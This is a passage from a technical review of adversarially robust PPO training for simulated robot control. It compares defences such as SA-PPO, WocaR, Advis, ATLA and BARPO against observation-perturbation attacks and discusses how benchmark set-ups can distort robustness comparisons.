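WocaR-PPO uses this network in two ways. It adds a multiple of Q_wc(s, a) to the advantage in the clipped objective, so the policy comes to prefer actions that remain good under attack. It also adds SA-PPO's penalty, multiplied in each state by

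V(s) − minₐ Q_wc(s, a)

The penalty is therefore larger when a wrong action could be disastrous, for example when the robot is close to falling. The method needs no extra simulator steps, but errors in Q_wc can lead to a worse policy. If the relaxation is loose, Q_wc also accounts for actions that no attacker could cause.

Here too, Andam and colleagues found differences between the paper and the published code. The code omits the multiplier on the penalty and calculates the possible actions for a budget of 0.01 on every task, a fifteenth of the usual test budget on HalfCheetah and Ant. When Andam and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah without SA-PPO's penalty, its natural return was 5,666 and its worst attacked return was −89. Li and colleagues measured 4,723 and 2,270 for the official version, which includes the penalty. The penalty may therefore provide much of WocaR-PPO's robustness,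 although differences between the experiments make this uncertain.

Other researchers change the network or its input instead of the objective. The structure of a *Lipschitz network* limits how much its output can change when the input changes. Nie and colleagues built one for policies with a short list of actions. Denoising methods such as CaDiff, discussed above, try to remove errors from the observation before the policy uses it.

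### Advis: estimating the attacked return from ordinary episodes

Andam and colleagues call their own method *Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Advis). Like WocaR-PPO, it tries to account for repeated attacks, but it needs no additional network. It takes RADIAL-PPO's worst-case probabilities and multiplies the ratios over an episode:

ρₜ = product over k ≤ t of π_wc(aₖ | sₖ)/π_old(aₖ | sₖ)

Multiplying each episode's return by its final weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the return under attack. The weights give more influence to episodes with many bad actions that an attacker could make more likely, and less to episodes that depend on good actions an attacker could prevent.

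Andam and colleagues tried three ways to add this estimate to PPO's objective, and none was best on every task. One maximises the estimated attacked return, one reduces the squared difference between the natural and attacked returns, and one penalises the difference only when the attacked return is lower.

The main difficulty is variance. If a perturbation shifts one mean torque by 0.2 standard deviations at every step, the variance of the weight after t steps is exp(0.04t) − 1. This is about 0.5 after 10 steps, 54 after 100 and 2 × 10¹⁷ after 1,000. A few episodes with enormous weights would then determine the whole estimate. Advis contains the variance in several ways:

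- It raises the perturbation budget gradually and reaches the full value after 75 per cent of training. The ratios therefore stay close to 1 early on, and the policy has become less sensitive by the time the budget is large.
- *Per-decision* importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, so later actions add no noise to earlier rewards.
- *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights. This introduces a bias that disappears with enough episodes, but it greatly reduces the variance.
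- The program calculates the weights over windows of consecutive steps instead of whole episodes, and it can limit very large or small weights.

The version that combines per-decision and weighted sampling had much lower variance than the others in tests. Weighted versions also generally performed better against the strongest attacks. An estimate from a short window cannot include damage that appears only after the window ends. Advis can carry weights over from one window to the next, but this brings back some of the variance.

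Andam and colleagues describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent, depending on the version. This would be correct if π_wc were a policy, but the formula sets the mean separately for each recorded action, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. For example, if a perturbation can move the mean by 0.2 standard deviations in either direction and the middle half of the torques have positive advantages, the probabilities add up to about 1.09. The average weight then grows to about 2.5 after 10 steps and to more than 8,000 after 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights largely removes this growth, but the result is still a pessimistic score rather than an estimate of the return under a particular attack.

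Advis also depends on what happened in the recorded episodes. If the robot never fell, no choice of weights can show how much a fall would lower the return. Advis still had the highest worst return under attack of the six methods tested on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, although on Hopper it also had the lowest natural return, 2,600. Its protection weakened quickly at larger budgets. On Walker2d, its lowest return under robust Sarsa fell from 3,190 at the usual ε of 0.05 to 910 at 0.1, still well above the SA-PPO penalty's 107.

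### Why early adversarial training failed

Early attempts to train on perturbed observations often made policies worse. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO with a critic attack on either half or all of the steps. On Hopper, the natural return fell from 3,168 to 174 with attacks on half the steps, and to 6 with attacks on all of them. On Walker2d it became negative, and on Humanoid it stayed below 250. These policies had hardly learned to move, so their worst returns under attack were also very low.

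There are several likely reasons. An untrained policy earns little reward even with true observations. Strong perturbations make it harder to discover which actions help. The critic is also untrained at first, so the attack follows gradients that have little to do with the task. Andam and colleagues found that raising the attack budget gradually was important for training against a learned attacker, which suggests that strong early attacks are part of the problem.

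A policy that learns to cope with the attack used in training may fail under a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues argue that the early methods used attacks too weak to produce robust policies.

Perturbed observations also hide information from the policy. If an attacker can make two different states look the same, a policy without memory must respond to both the same way, even if they require different actions. For a fixed attacker, the policy therefore faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and memory can help. In the grid where an attacker repeatedly drove the ordinary best policy into a trap, Zhang and colleagues used a POMDP solver to find a policy that was robust to the same attacker. This policy uses past observations and actions as well as the current observation.

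### ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA

Zhang and colleagues designed *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA) to provide stronger attacks during training. ATLA-PPO repeats two stages:

1. It keeps the policy fixed and trains an SA-RL attacker with PPO.
2. It keeps the attacker fixed and trains the policy with PPO on episodes in which the attacker perturbs every observation.

The attacker therefore improves along with the policy. The method does not guarantee robustness, because the policy may become vulnerable to an earlier attacker while learning to resist the current one.

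The strongest version combines alternating training against a learned attacker with SA-PPO's penalty and an LSTM, a recurrent network that adds memory. On HalfCheetah, its worst return under attack was 4,806, compared with −660 for plain PPO. Andam and colleagues tested two of these changes separately on HalfCheetah. The worst return under attack was 343 with alternating training alone and 3,796 with the penalty alone. Their attacks and settings were different, so these figures do not measure how much each change contributed to the 4,806, but they suggest that the learned attacker is not the main reason for it.

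PA-ATLA replaces the SA-RL attacker with PA-AD, whose network chooses a change in the action instead of a perturbation of the observation. In tests by Andam and colleagues, PA-ATLA's lowest return under attack was higher than ATLA's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but lower on Hopper.

Both methods need two additional networks, plus extra simulator steps to train the attacker. The table gives Andam and colleagues' training times on HalfCheetah, relative to plain PPO.

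| Method | Addition to PPO | Extra networks | Extra simulator steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | KL penalty | no | no | 1.9 |
| RADIAL-PPO | worst-case probability ratios | no | no | 2.0 |
| WocaR-PPO | worst-case action values | yes | no | 2.1 |
| Advis | reweighted episodes | no | no | 1.4 |
| ATLA-PPO | learned attacker | yes | yes | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | attacker that chooses actions | yes | yes | 3.9 |

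The Advis figure comes from a run with a batch size close to the other methods' batch sizes. With more parallel simulators and larger batches, Advis took less time than plain PPO, so the comparison depends partly on the implementation.

### Worst-case training and its cost

Li and colleagues studied *adversarially robust policy optimization* (ARPO), in which PPO maximises only the return under the strongest attacker it can find. Compared with plain PPO, ARPO reduced the natural return by 32 per cent on Hopper, 55 per cent on Walker2d, 68 per cent on Ant and 72 per cent on HalfCheetah. Its lowest return under attack was higher than plain PPO's on all four tasks. On Ant it rose from −3,107 to 1,648, slightly below ARPO's natural return of 1,709.

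Li and colleagues argue that a policy can be robust without ARPO's low natural return. If perturbations never change the optimal action, standard and robust training have the same ideal solution. Li and colleagues attribute the low return to extra stationary policies, where training can stop before reaching that solution.

Training against the strongest attacker can get stuck at a suboptimal policy because the attacker lowers the objective most where the policy is fragile. For example, fragile policies may lie between two robust ones, one slow and one fast. Ordinary training can move from the slow policy to the fast one if the natural return rises along the way. Under attack, the policies in between earn almost nothing, so a gradient method that starts near the slow policy stays there.

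### BARPO's weaker attacker

Li and colleagues designed *bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization* (BARPO) to make such better policies easier to reach. BARPO still trains the policy on perturbed observations, but the attacker no longer minimises the return. Instead, it uses the MAD attack from the previous section:

ν(s) = the ŝ in B(s) that maximises KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ))

SGLD searches for this observation, and the policy update then treats it as fixed. The practical version, BAR-PPO, also includes the ordinary PPO objective on true observations, which Li and colleagues call guidance.

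SA-PPO penalises the KL divergence caused by the same worst observation, even if the changed action is harmless, whereas BARPO applies the perturbation and measures the resulting reward. Under BARPO, a large change in torque therefore matters only if it affects the robot's performance.

Li and colleagues justify using KL with a theorem about attackers that lower the value through a few gradient steps. When the perturbation causes only a small KL divergence, the loss of value is at least a constant times that divergence, apart from smaller terms. This does not prove that the observation with the largest KL divergence is the most harmful one. The two can be very different, since plain PPO kept 97 per cent of its return under MAD on Walker2d. However, BARPO is meant to use a weaker attacker.

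The table shows natural returns, then the worst returns under the six standard attacks. The approximate values in the row for ARPO with guidance are calculated from the percentage changes that Li and colleagues report.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
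| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| ARPO with guidance | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / about 1,090 | about 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

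BAR-PPO had the highest worst attacked return on every task. Its lead over SA-PPO on Hopper was only 54 points and could be due to chance, but on Walker2d it got more than twice the return of any of the three earlier methods. Li and colleagues did not include ATLA or PA-ATLA, so their comparison does not show whether BARPO is better than other methods that train against an attacker. Andam and colleagues did not test BARPO either, so there is no direct comparison between BARPO and Advis.

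### Testing the explanation

The proofs about extra stationary policies use small constructed examples. In the problem with two states and two actions described earlier, worst-case training ends at a robust policy with a poor natural return. In another, two parts of the set of robust policies connect only through a single policy, so training that cannot pass through it must become fragile to get from one part to the other. Li and colleagues found in a simple example that about a third of the starting policies led to a poor stationary policy. These results show that extra stationary policies can trap training, but not how often this happens with neural networks that have thousands of parameters.

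The convergence theorem is more general, but it does not distinguish good stationary policies from bad ones. It bounds the average squared gradient by a level that depends on the attacker's error, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K updates. The proof assumes that the estimated value is locally *strongly convex* in the perturbation, meaning it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount. A value that changes linearly with the observation error, so that the worst error lies at a corner of the box, does not satisfy this condition.

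The MuJoCo results are good evidence that ARPO has an optimisation problem. BAR-PPO's worst attacked return was higher than ARPO's on all four tasks, even though ARPO trains for the return under attack. ARPO therefore seems to have failed to find policies that are better by its own standard. The true worst-case attack could reverse the order, but this is unlikely on HalfCheetah, where the difference is about 2,100 points.

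Changing only the attacker also had a large effect. BARPO without guidance had a natural return 75 to 156 per cent higher than ARPO's, and its worst attacked return was 4 to 209 per cent higher. The strongest attacker therefore makes training harder in these tasks, but the higher returns do not show that ARPO had stopped at a stationary policy. A strong attacker could also make the gradient estimates noisier or change too quickly for the policy to adapt. Measuring the gradient at the end of training and restarting ARPO from BARPO's final policy would help separate these explanations. If ARPO were stuck at a poor stationary policy, it should be able to keep or improve BARPO's policy when started from it.

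A further cause may be that ARPO trains only on perturbed observations. On Hopper, its policy earned 2,101 with true observations but 3,156 under the critic attack, a difference of about nine times its standard error. The higher return exceeds plain PPO's natural return, so the policy could clearly hop well, but it seems to have adapted to perturbed readings and performed worse with correct ones.

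The results with guidance support this second explanation. Adding the ordinary PPO objective to ARPO raised its natural return from 1,412 to 4,997 on HalfCheetah and from 1,709 to about 5,390 on Ant, without weakening the attacker. Training on true observations therefore removed most of the loss in natural return. ARPO with guidance was still less robust than BAR-PPO, whose worst attacked returns on these two tasks were more than twice as high. The choice of attacker seems to matter most for the attacked return, and training on true observations for the natural return, though the two effects overlap.

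### How much natural return robustness costs

A simple example shows that robustness need not reduce the natural return. A controller sets the torque, and it can only multiply the tilt reading by a fixed factor. The ideal torque is 10 times the true tilt, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The cost is the squared torque error, and an attacker can change the tilt reading by up to ε.

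| Budget ε | Factor | Natural cost | Attacked cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 0.063 | 0.145 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.063 | 0.225 |

At ε = 0.03, the best controller for true observations is also the best under attack, and halving its factor raises both the natural cost and the attacked cost. At ε = 0.05, halving the factor reduces the attacked cost by 10 per cent but increases the natural cost. The trade-off begins when ε exceeds the average size of the tilt, about 0.04. An attacker who can change many entries at once may reach this point with a much smaller budget per entry. SA-PPO's penalty would lower the factor at either budget, because it penalises sensitivity even when a sensitive controller is the best choice.

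In the tests by Li and colleagues, SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO, WocaR-PPO and BAR-PPO all had higher natural returns than plain PPO on Hopper. All four had lower natural returns than plain PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, although SA-PPO's was only 14 points lower on Ant. The higher returns on Hopper may mean that the methods improved training in general, since the best policy under attack cannot have a higher natural return than the best policy for true observations.

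Whether a sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an operator cares about the average return, and a share p of episodes faces the worst attack found, a robust policy is better once p exceeds

(natural return lost)/(natural return lost + attacked return gained)

On HalfCheetah, BAR-PPO's natural return is 211 points lower than plain PPO's, but its return under attack is 3,394 points higher, so it is better if more than 6 per cent of episodes face such an attack. ARPO's natural return is 3,636 points lower and its attacked return 1,292 points higher, so its threshold is 74 per cent. In the Walker2d tests by Andam and colleagues, WocaR-PPO had the highest natural return, 6,403, but its worst attacked return was only 185. Advis had a natural return of 4,627 and a worst attacked return of 2,155, so it would be the better choice only if at least about 47 per cent of episodes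 faced the worst attack. An operator who must avoid even rare falls would accept a much larger loss of natural return than these averages suggest.

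## PPO as a baseline: how robustness comparisons are run and where they mislead

Papers on robust reinforcement learning usually report how much better a new method withstands attacks than plain PPO. The size of the improvement depends on how the experimenters run the test as well as on the method. A typical comparison has four steps:

1. Train several agents with each method, changing only the random seed.
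2. Choose one agent per method.
3. Attack it in several ways at one budget ε.
4. Report its natural return and its lowest return under any attack.

Li and colleagues followed this procedure. They trained 17 agents per method, used the official code for earlier defences, and reported results for the median agent. Andam and colleagues made different choices at almost every step, and the two studies rank the defences RADIAL and WocaR in opposite order.

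### How the set-up changes the result

Which trained agent a paper reports can change a method's score by hundreds of points. Suppose the method's worst attacked return varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 500. The median of 17 runs is then close to the method's average, but the best of 17 is typically about 900 points higher. A user who trains one agent can expect a return near the median, while the best run indicates what the method can achieve with enough attempts.

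To choose the settings for each method, Andam and colleagues discarded agents with poor natural returns, tested the rest against 20 random attackers, and kept the settings that did best against the full set of attackers. The published scores come from the same full set, so they are probably somewhat too high. This procedure also favours methods with more settings to try. The learning rates, penalty weights and discounting options listed for Advis, their own method, give at least 90 combinations. The list for SA-PPO's penalty gives 24, or 72 if the policy and the critic can have different learning rates.

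Differences in training length can also make comparisons misleading. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps and left out ACoE because it had not converged by then. But Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust training methods and tests, that ATLA's official configuration trains the policy for about 5 million steps. ATLA's low scores after 2 million steps may therefore be partly due to short training. The original ATLA experiments gave plain PPO only 2 million steps, so some of ATLA's advantage there may come from training for two and a half times as long.

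The strongest version of ATLA also has a recurrent network, which plain PPO usually lacks. Training plain PPO with the same recurrent network and the same number of steps would show how much of the improvement comes from the attacker.

The underlying algorithm can change the result of a comparison. When Andam and colleagues added Advis and SA-PPO's penalty to PPO, Advis scored 250 points higher on Hopper under the robust Sarsa attack. When they added both to A3C, the difference was only 4 points.

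Simulator versions are another source of differences. The older defence programs need the "v2" MuJoCo tasks, which nobody maintains any more, while Andam and colleagues used "v5". The number of observation entries changes between versions for Ant but stays at 17 for HalfCheetah, though other details of the simulation may differ.

### Raw and normalised observations

The same ε can allow very different errors depending on whether it applies before or after normalisation. Suppose a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and its speed has a standard deviation of 5 radians per second. If ε = 0.15 applies to raw observations, the angle error can reach 75 per cent of its standard deviation, but the speed error can reach only 3 per cent. If it applies to normalised observations, both errors can reach 15 per cent, which is 0.03 radians for the angle and 0.75 radians per second for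 the speed.

Normalisation can also make a test easier for a slow robot. Programs usually calculate the standard deviation from the states that the agent itself visits. If a cautious policy's joint speeds have a standard deviation of only 1 radian per second, the same ε allows a speed error of 0.15 instead of 0.75. A method that teaches a robot to move less may therefore face smaller physical errors than plain PPO at the same nominal budget. Using one fixed scale for all agents would avoid this.

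Chen and colleagues state that they apply ε to normalised observations when training ATLA. Andam and colleagues probably also apply ε after normalisation, because their published example configuration normalises observations and their program saves each agent's own mean and variance.

### Implementation details and PPO's lead over TRPO

Concerns about such comparisons predate the work on robustness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different random seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. They also found large differences between programs that supposedly implemented the same algorithm.

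Engstrom and colleagues found that most of the difference between standard PPO and standard TRPO came from details outside PPO's clipped objective, such as reward scaling, observation normalisation and a falling learning rate. On Humanoid, standard PPO, which includes these details, scored 806, while standard TRPO, which does not, scored 586. PPO's score fell to 674 without the details, and TRPO's rose to 1,030 with them. When both algorithms had the details, PPO kept a small lead on Walker2d (3,292 to 3,050) and Hopper (2,513 to 2,466).

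A later study supports clipping more strongly. In *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 250,000 agents. They recommended PPO's clipped objective, but also observation normalisation and several other choices.

These studies measured natural returns, but their lesson also applies to robustness. Plain PPO's natural return on HalfCheetah was 7,117 in tests by Zhang and colleagues and 5,048 in tests by Li and colleagues. A robust method that scored 6,000 would seem to lose 1,117 points of natural return against the first baseline and gain 952 against the second, so a baseline score copied from another paper is almost useless.

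### Testing each agent against 2,328 attackers

The strength of a learned attacker depends on its training settings, and earlier studies typically tried between 30 and 200 attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328:

- 1,296 PA-AD attackers, from 432 combinations of settings with three seeds each
- 600 SA-RL attackers
- 432 robust Sarsa attackers

Testing six defences this way took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or about 36 minutes per attacker.

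To check whether so many were necessary, they ranked the 432 PA-AD settings by how much each damaged each defence. They then compared the strongest 5 per cent for different defences, about 22 settings each, using the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share 11 settings have a similarity of 0.33. The similarities were low, so an experimenter who tunes an attacker against plain PPO and reuses its settings on a new defence may overestimate the defence's robustness.

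Chance could explain some of the disagreement between the lists, because retraining an attacker with a new seed can change its strength. Comparing the lists from two sets of seeds against the same defence would show how much. A small search can easily miss the strongest attackers. If 5 per cent of settings are effective against an agent, a search of 7 random settings has a 70 per cent chance of missing them all, and a search of 30 has a 21 per cent chance. Andam and colleagues also tried random searches with 7 to 56 robust Sarsa settings against PA-ATLA. None found a stronger attack than the full grid, although the larger searches came closer.

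The table shows each method's natural return followed by its worst attacked return. "SA penalty" is SA-PPO's KL penalty.

| Method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
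| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

These results don't include plain PPO, so they show which defence did best but not how much any defence improved on it. On HalfCheetah, Advis led RADIAL by 83 points, which is small compared with the variation between episodes.

Robust Sarsa, which does not plan ahead, was the strongest attack in 10 of the 18 cases. SA-RL was strongest in 7 and PA-AD in only 1, although PA-AD had more attackers than the other two together. When Li and colleagues attacked plain PPO, SA-RL or PA-AD was strongest on every task. Careful tuning may have made robust Sarsa more competitive, or the PA-AD attack may have been weaker than usual. The appendix formula for PA-AD omits the action that the attacking network chooses. The main text includes it, so the omission is probably a misprint, but code based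 on the appendix formula would ignore the attacking network.

### Means, minimums and tails

The average over many attackers can hide a severe weakness. In one comparison of five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks, an agent that failed completely against some attackers ranked above one with no such failures by both mean and median. Andam and colleagues therefore recommend the minimum and the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), here the average return over a chosen share of the strongest attackers.

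The share of attackers used can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis beat the SA penalty when the share was at most 2 per cent, or about 47 of the 2,328 attackers. The SA penalty was better at larger shares, up to the 10 per cent tested. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis was better at every share from 1 to 10 per cent.

However, a share of attackers depends on which settings the experimenters included, so it is not a probability of being attacked. Adding many weak attackers would raise every CVaR without making any agent safer. Over half of the attackers here use PA-AD, so CVaR also gives that attack more weight. The minimum avoids both problems, though it depends more on a single result.

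The score against each attacker can also hide failures. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack and reported the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the returns. A robot that fell immediately in 20 per cent of episodes and walked perfectly in the rest would get a perfect score. The interquartile mean can also leave out successes, as with WocaR's score of 185 on Walker2d. The standard deviation was 1,907, about what one would expect if the robot kept its natural return in a tenth of the episodes and fell early in the others. The ordinary mean would then have been about 800.

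### Errors that spread between programs

Many defences share code. The WocaR code builds on the ATLA code, which builds on the SA-PPO code, and a single file often contains several training methods as well as the attacks. The faulty SGLD search in SA-PPO spread to later programs this way. Several papers can therefore report similar results for a method because their code contains the same error.

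Andam and colleagues rewrote the main defences and attacks in a new library, *advrl*, with a separate file for each method. Their results are a more independent check than another run of the old code, but the rewritten versions may contain new mistakes. They also deliberately differ from the old ones in several places, so disagreements between the new and old results are harder to interpret.

### Why two studies disagree about RADIAL and WocaR

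Li and colleagues found that WocaR had a higher worst return under attack than RADIAL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, while Andam and colleagues found the opposite on all three. A single unlucky training run is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The table gives the returns on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15, where the gap is largest, and includes SA-PPO.

| Method | Study | Natural | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
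|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | Li and colleagues | 4,780 | 2,727 | 1,443 | 1,551 |
| SA-PPO | Andam and colleagues | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| RADIAL | Li and colleagues | 4,739 | 1,327 | 1,522 | 1,968 |
| RADIAL | Andam and colleagues | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| WocaR | Li and colleagues | 4,723 | 3,302 | 2,270 | 2,498 |
| WocaR | Andam and colleagues | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |

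A more thorough search for attackers cannot explain RADIAL's higher score, because extra attackers can only lower the minimum. The attacks Andam and colleagues used were not generally weak either, since they reduced the returns of ATLA and WocaR to almost nothing on the same task. So the two RADIAL policies must have differed. The one Andam and colleagues trained lost less than 1 per cent of its return under any attack.

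Several differences between the studies could be responsible:

| Difference | Li and colleagues | Andam and colleagues | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL's objective | official code, smallest of six terms | formula in the RADIAL paper | established |
| SA-PPO's penalty in WocaR | included | left out | established |
| Budget for WocaR's worst actions | 0.01 in the official code | rises to the full ε | established |
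| Choice of agent | median of 17 | best settings, three seeds | established |
| Score for one attack | mean of 50 episodes | middle half of 1,000 episodes | established |
| Simulator | probably v2 | v5 | probable |
| Number of attackers | unconfirmed | 2,328 | unconfirmed |
| Training length and network | unconfirmed | 2 million steps, two layers of 64 units | unconfirmed |

SA-PPO has the same basic objective in both studies, yet its worst attacked return rose by about 2,350 points, almost as much as RADIAL's rise of 2,700. Much of RADIAL's increase may therefore come from something that affected both methods, such as the choice of agent, the tuning or the simulator, rather than from its new objective.

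WocaR's score fell by about 2,360 points while the other two rose, so the drop probably has a separate cause. The missing penalty is the most likely cause, because the penalty alone did well in the same tests. The larger set of attackers may also have contributed.

Two more experiments would resolve most of this uncertainty. One would train RADIAL with both objectives in the new library, and WocaR with and without the penalty, to measure the effect of the changes to the methods. The other would attack the median agent of the 17 as well as the best one, to measure the effect of selecting the best. Without these experiments, neither study shows that RADIAL or WocaR is generally the more robust method.

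### What RobustRLlib shows about PPO

RobustRLlib contains 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones, including PPO, and tests them under 273 disturbances, most of which do not perturb observations. The main comparison covers 20 methods and 220 disturbances, which change gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction, wind or actions. Chen and colleagues put scores on a common scale, where 0 is usually the return of a random policy and 100 that of a strong one. Robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe.

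The choice of baseline affects how large the benefit of robust training seems. Online methods that change the learner, such as ATLA, scored 9.5 points above the average of all six standard methods, but only 5.5 above the algorithm each was built on. For methods that change the training environment, the figures were 9.6 and 6.6. The smaller figures are better estimates of what robust training adds, although ATLA's longer training still affects the comparison.

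PPO is also not the strongest standard method on every task. Methods that reuse old data, such as Soft Actor-Critic, generally scored higher on the MuJoCo walking tasks, while methods that learn only from recent data, such as PPO, did better in a maze and in a car-racing game. A robust version of PPO can therefore beat plain PPO on Hopper and still score below Soft Actor-Critic under the same disturbance. The library includes TRPO only as part of another robust method, so it has no comparison of plain TRPO with PPO.

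For single observation perturbations, Chen and colleagues tested only Hopper. They used three kinds of random noise and the MAD attack at ε = 0.02 and 0.05, both below the usual budget of 0.075. ATLA with SA-PPO's penalty did best, but because the tests included no learned attackers, this result shows resistance only to fairly mild perturbations. It is also unclear how they ran MAD against this policy, because the library's version of the attack requires a network without memory and the policy's network is recurrent.

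Two further tasks simulate commercial robots in another simulator, Isaac Lab. A Unitree G1 humanoid has to walk, and a Franka arm has to open a drawer. In each of these tasks, Chen and colleagues gave every method the same total amount of data, which ATLA apparently had to divide between the policy and the attacker. ATLA's policy therefore had more data than plain PPO's on Hopper but less on these tasks.

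The results show why reward alone is a poor basis for comparison. Under changed physical conditions, PPO trained with randomised physics opened the drawer about as often as SPiDR-PPO, which also limits costs and succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes. But SPiDR-PPO kept joint strain within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes, while PPO with randomised physics never did. On the humanoid, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their actions were delayed.

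### Path finding with several robots

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses plain PPO as the baseline for a different kind of task. Four robots, all using the same policy, move on an 8 × 8 grid. Each must reach its own goal within 64 steps, and a wrong move by one can block another. Each robot sees the obstacles, the other robots and a hint towards its goal within a 5 × 5 window, so its observation has 75 entries, each 0 or 1.

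Ahmed compared plain PPO with two defences. The first, Adv-PPO, trains on perturbed observations and adds SA-PPO's penalty and a smoothness term. The second continues from Adv-PPO and adds a term called MACER, which rewards the policy for choosing the same action when its observation contains random noise. The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals, with 30 episodes for each of 21 attack settings.

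| Method | True observations | Average over 21 attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |

The improvement from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent depends heavily on the attack. Ahmed attributes the 2.5 per cent to a single FGSM step at ε = 0.20. When a stronger search with ten smaller steps and five random starts attacked plain PPO at the same ε, 72.5 per cent of the robots still reached their goals. The best defence scored 82.5 per cent in that test, a lead of 10 points instead of 75. At ε = 0.30, plain PPO scored 42.5 per cent and the best defence 75.8 per cent. Surprisingly, the longer search did much less damage than the single step, and Ahmed does not explain why. The defences kept the same order in both tests, but the size of their advantage over plain PPO remains uncertain.

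The baseline also had less training, because Ahmed started the defences from the finished PPO policy and then trained them for as many steps again. For Adv-PPO, Ahmed also kept the version of the policy that did best on a separate set of attacked episodes. Ahmed found that this selection rule alone led to much better worst-case behaviour than selecting by the success rate with true observations. Using the same rule for plain PPO would make the comparison fairer.

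The results for plain PPO and Adv-PPO come from one training run each. Adv-PPO's higher success rate with true observations amounts to one extra robot out of 120. Ahmed repeated the MACER stage three times, and the worst results were 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 per cent, all above Adv-PPO's 59.2.

Rounding the observations would be a simpler defence and also a useful baseline. Every true entry is 0 or 1, so rounding each received entry to the nearer value removes any perturbation smaller than 0.5. Plain PPO with rounding would keep its full 95.8 per cent under the gradient attacks at ε = 0.20 and 0.30. Ahmed deliberately excludes any processing of observations before the policy receives them. This makes sense for studying training methods, but someone building a real system would probably try rounding first. Rounding would not protect against a sensor that reports a wall where none exists.

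### What it means to beat plain PPO

Plain PPO is often a very weak baseline under attack. A HalfCheetah that never applies torque gets a return of about 0, because its reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and no observation perturbation can change that. This motionless robot has a higher worst attacked return than the plain PPO policy that Li and colleagues tested, which fell to −213, and the WocaR policy that Andam and colleagues tested, which fell to −89. A higher worst attacked return is therefore useful only if the natural return also stays high.

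If a method beats plain PPO with the same training data, network, selection and attack effort, its changes to training helped against the attacks tried. Training plain PPO with random observation noise would be a further check, because a method that trains against a learned attacker should at least do better than this alternative, which needs much less computation. To support the claim that one component caused the gain, such as ATLA's learned attacker or WocaR's worst-case values, the experimenters also need to remove it and repeat the test.

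A defended policy that outperforms plain PPO under the tested attacks may not do so under stronger ones, which could exploit weaknesses that the tested attacks missed.
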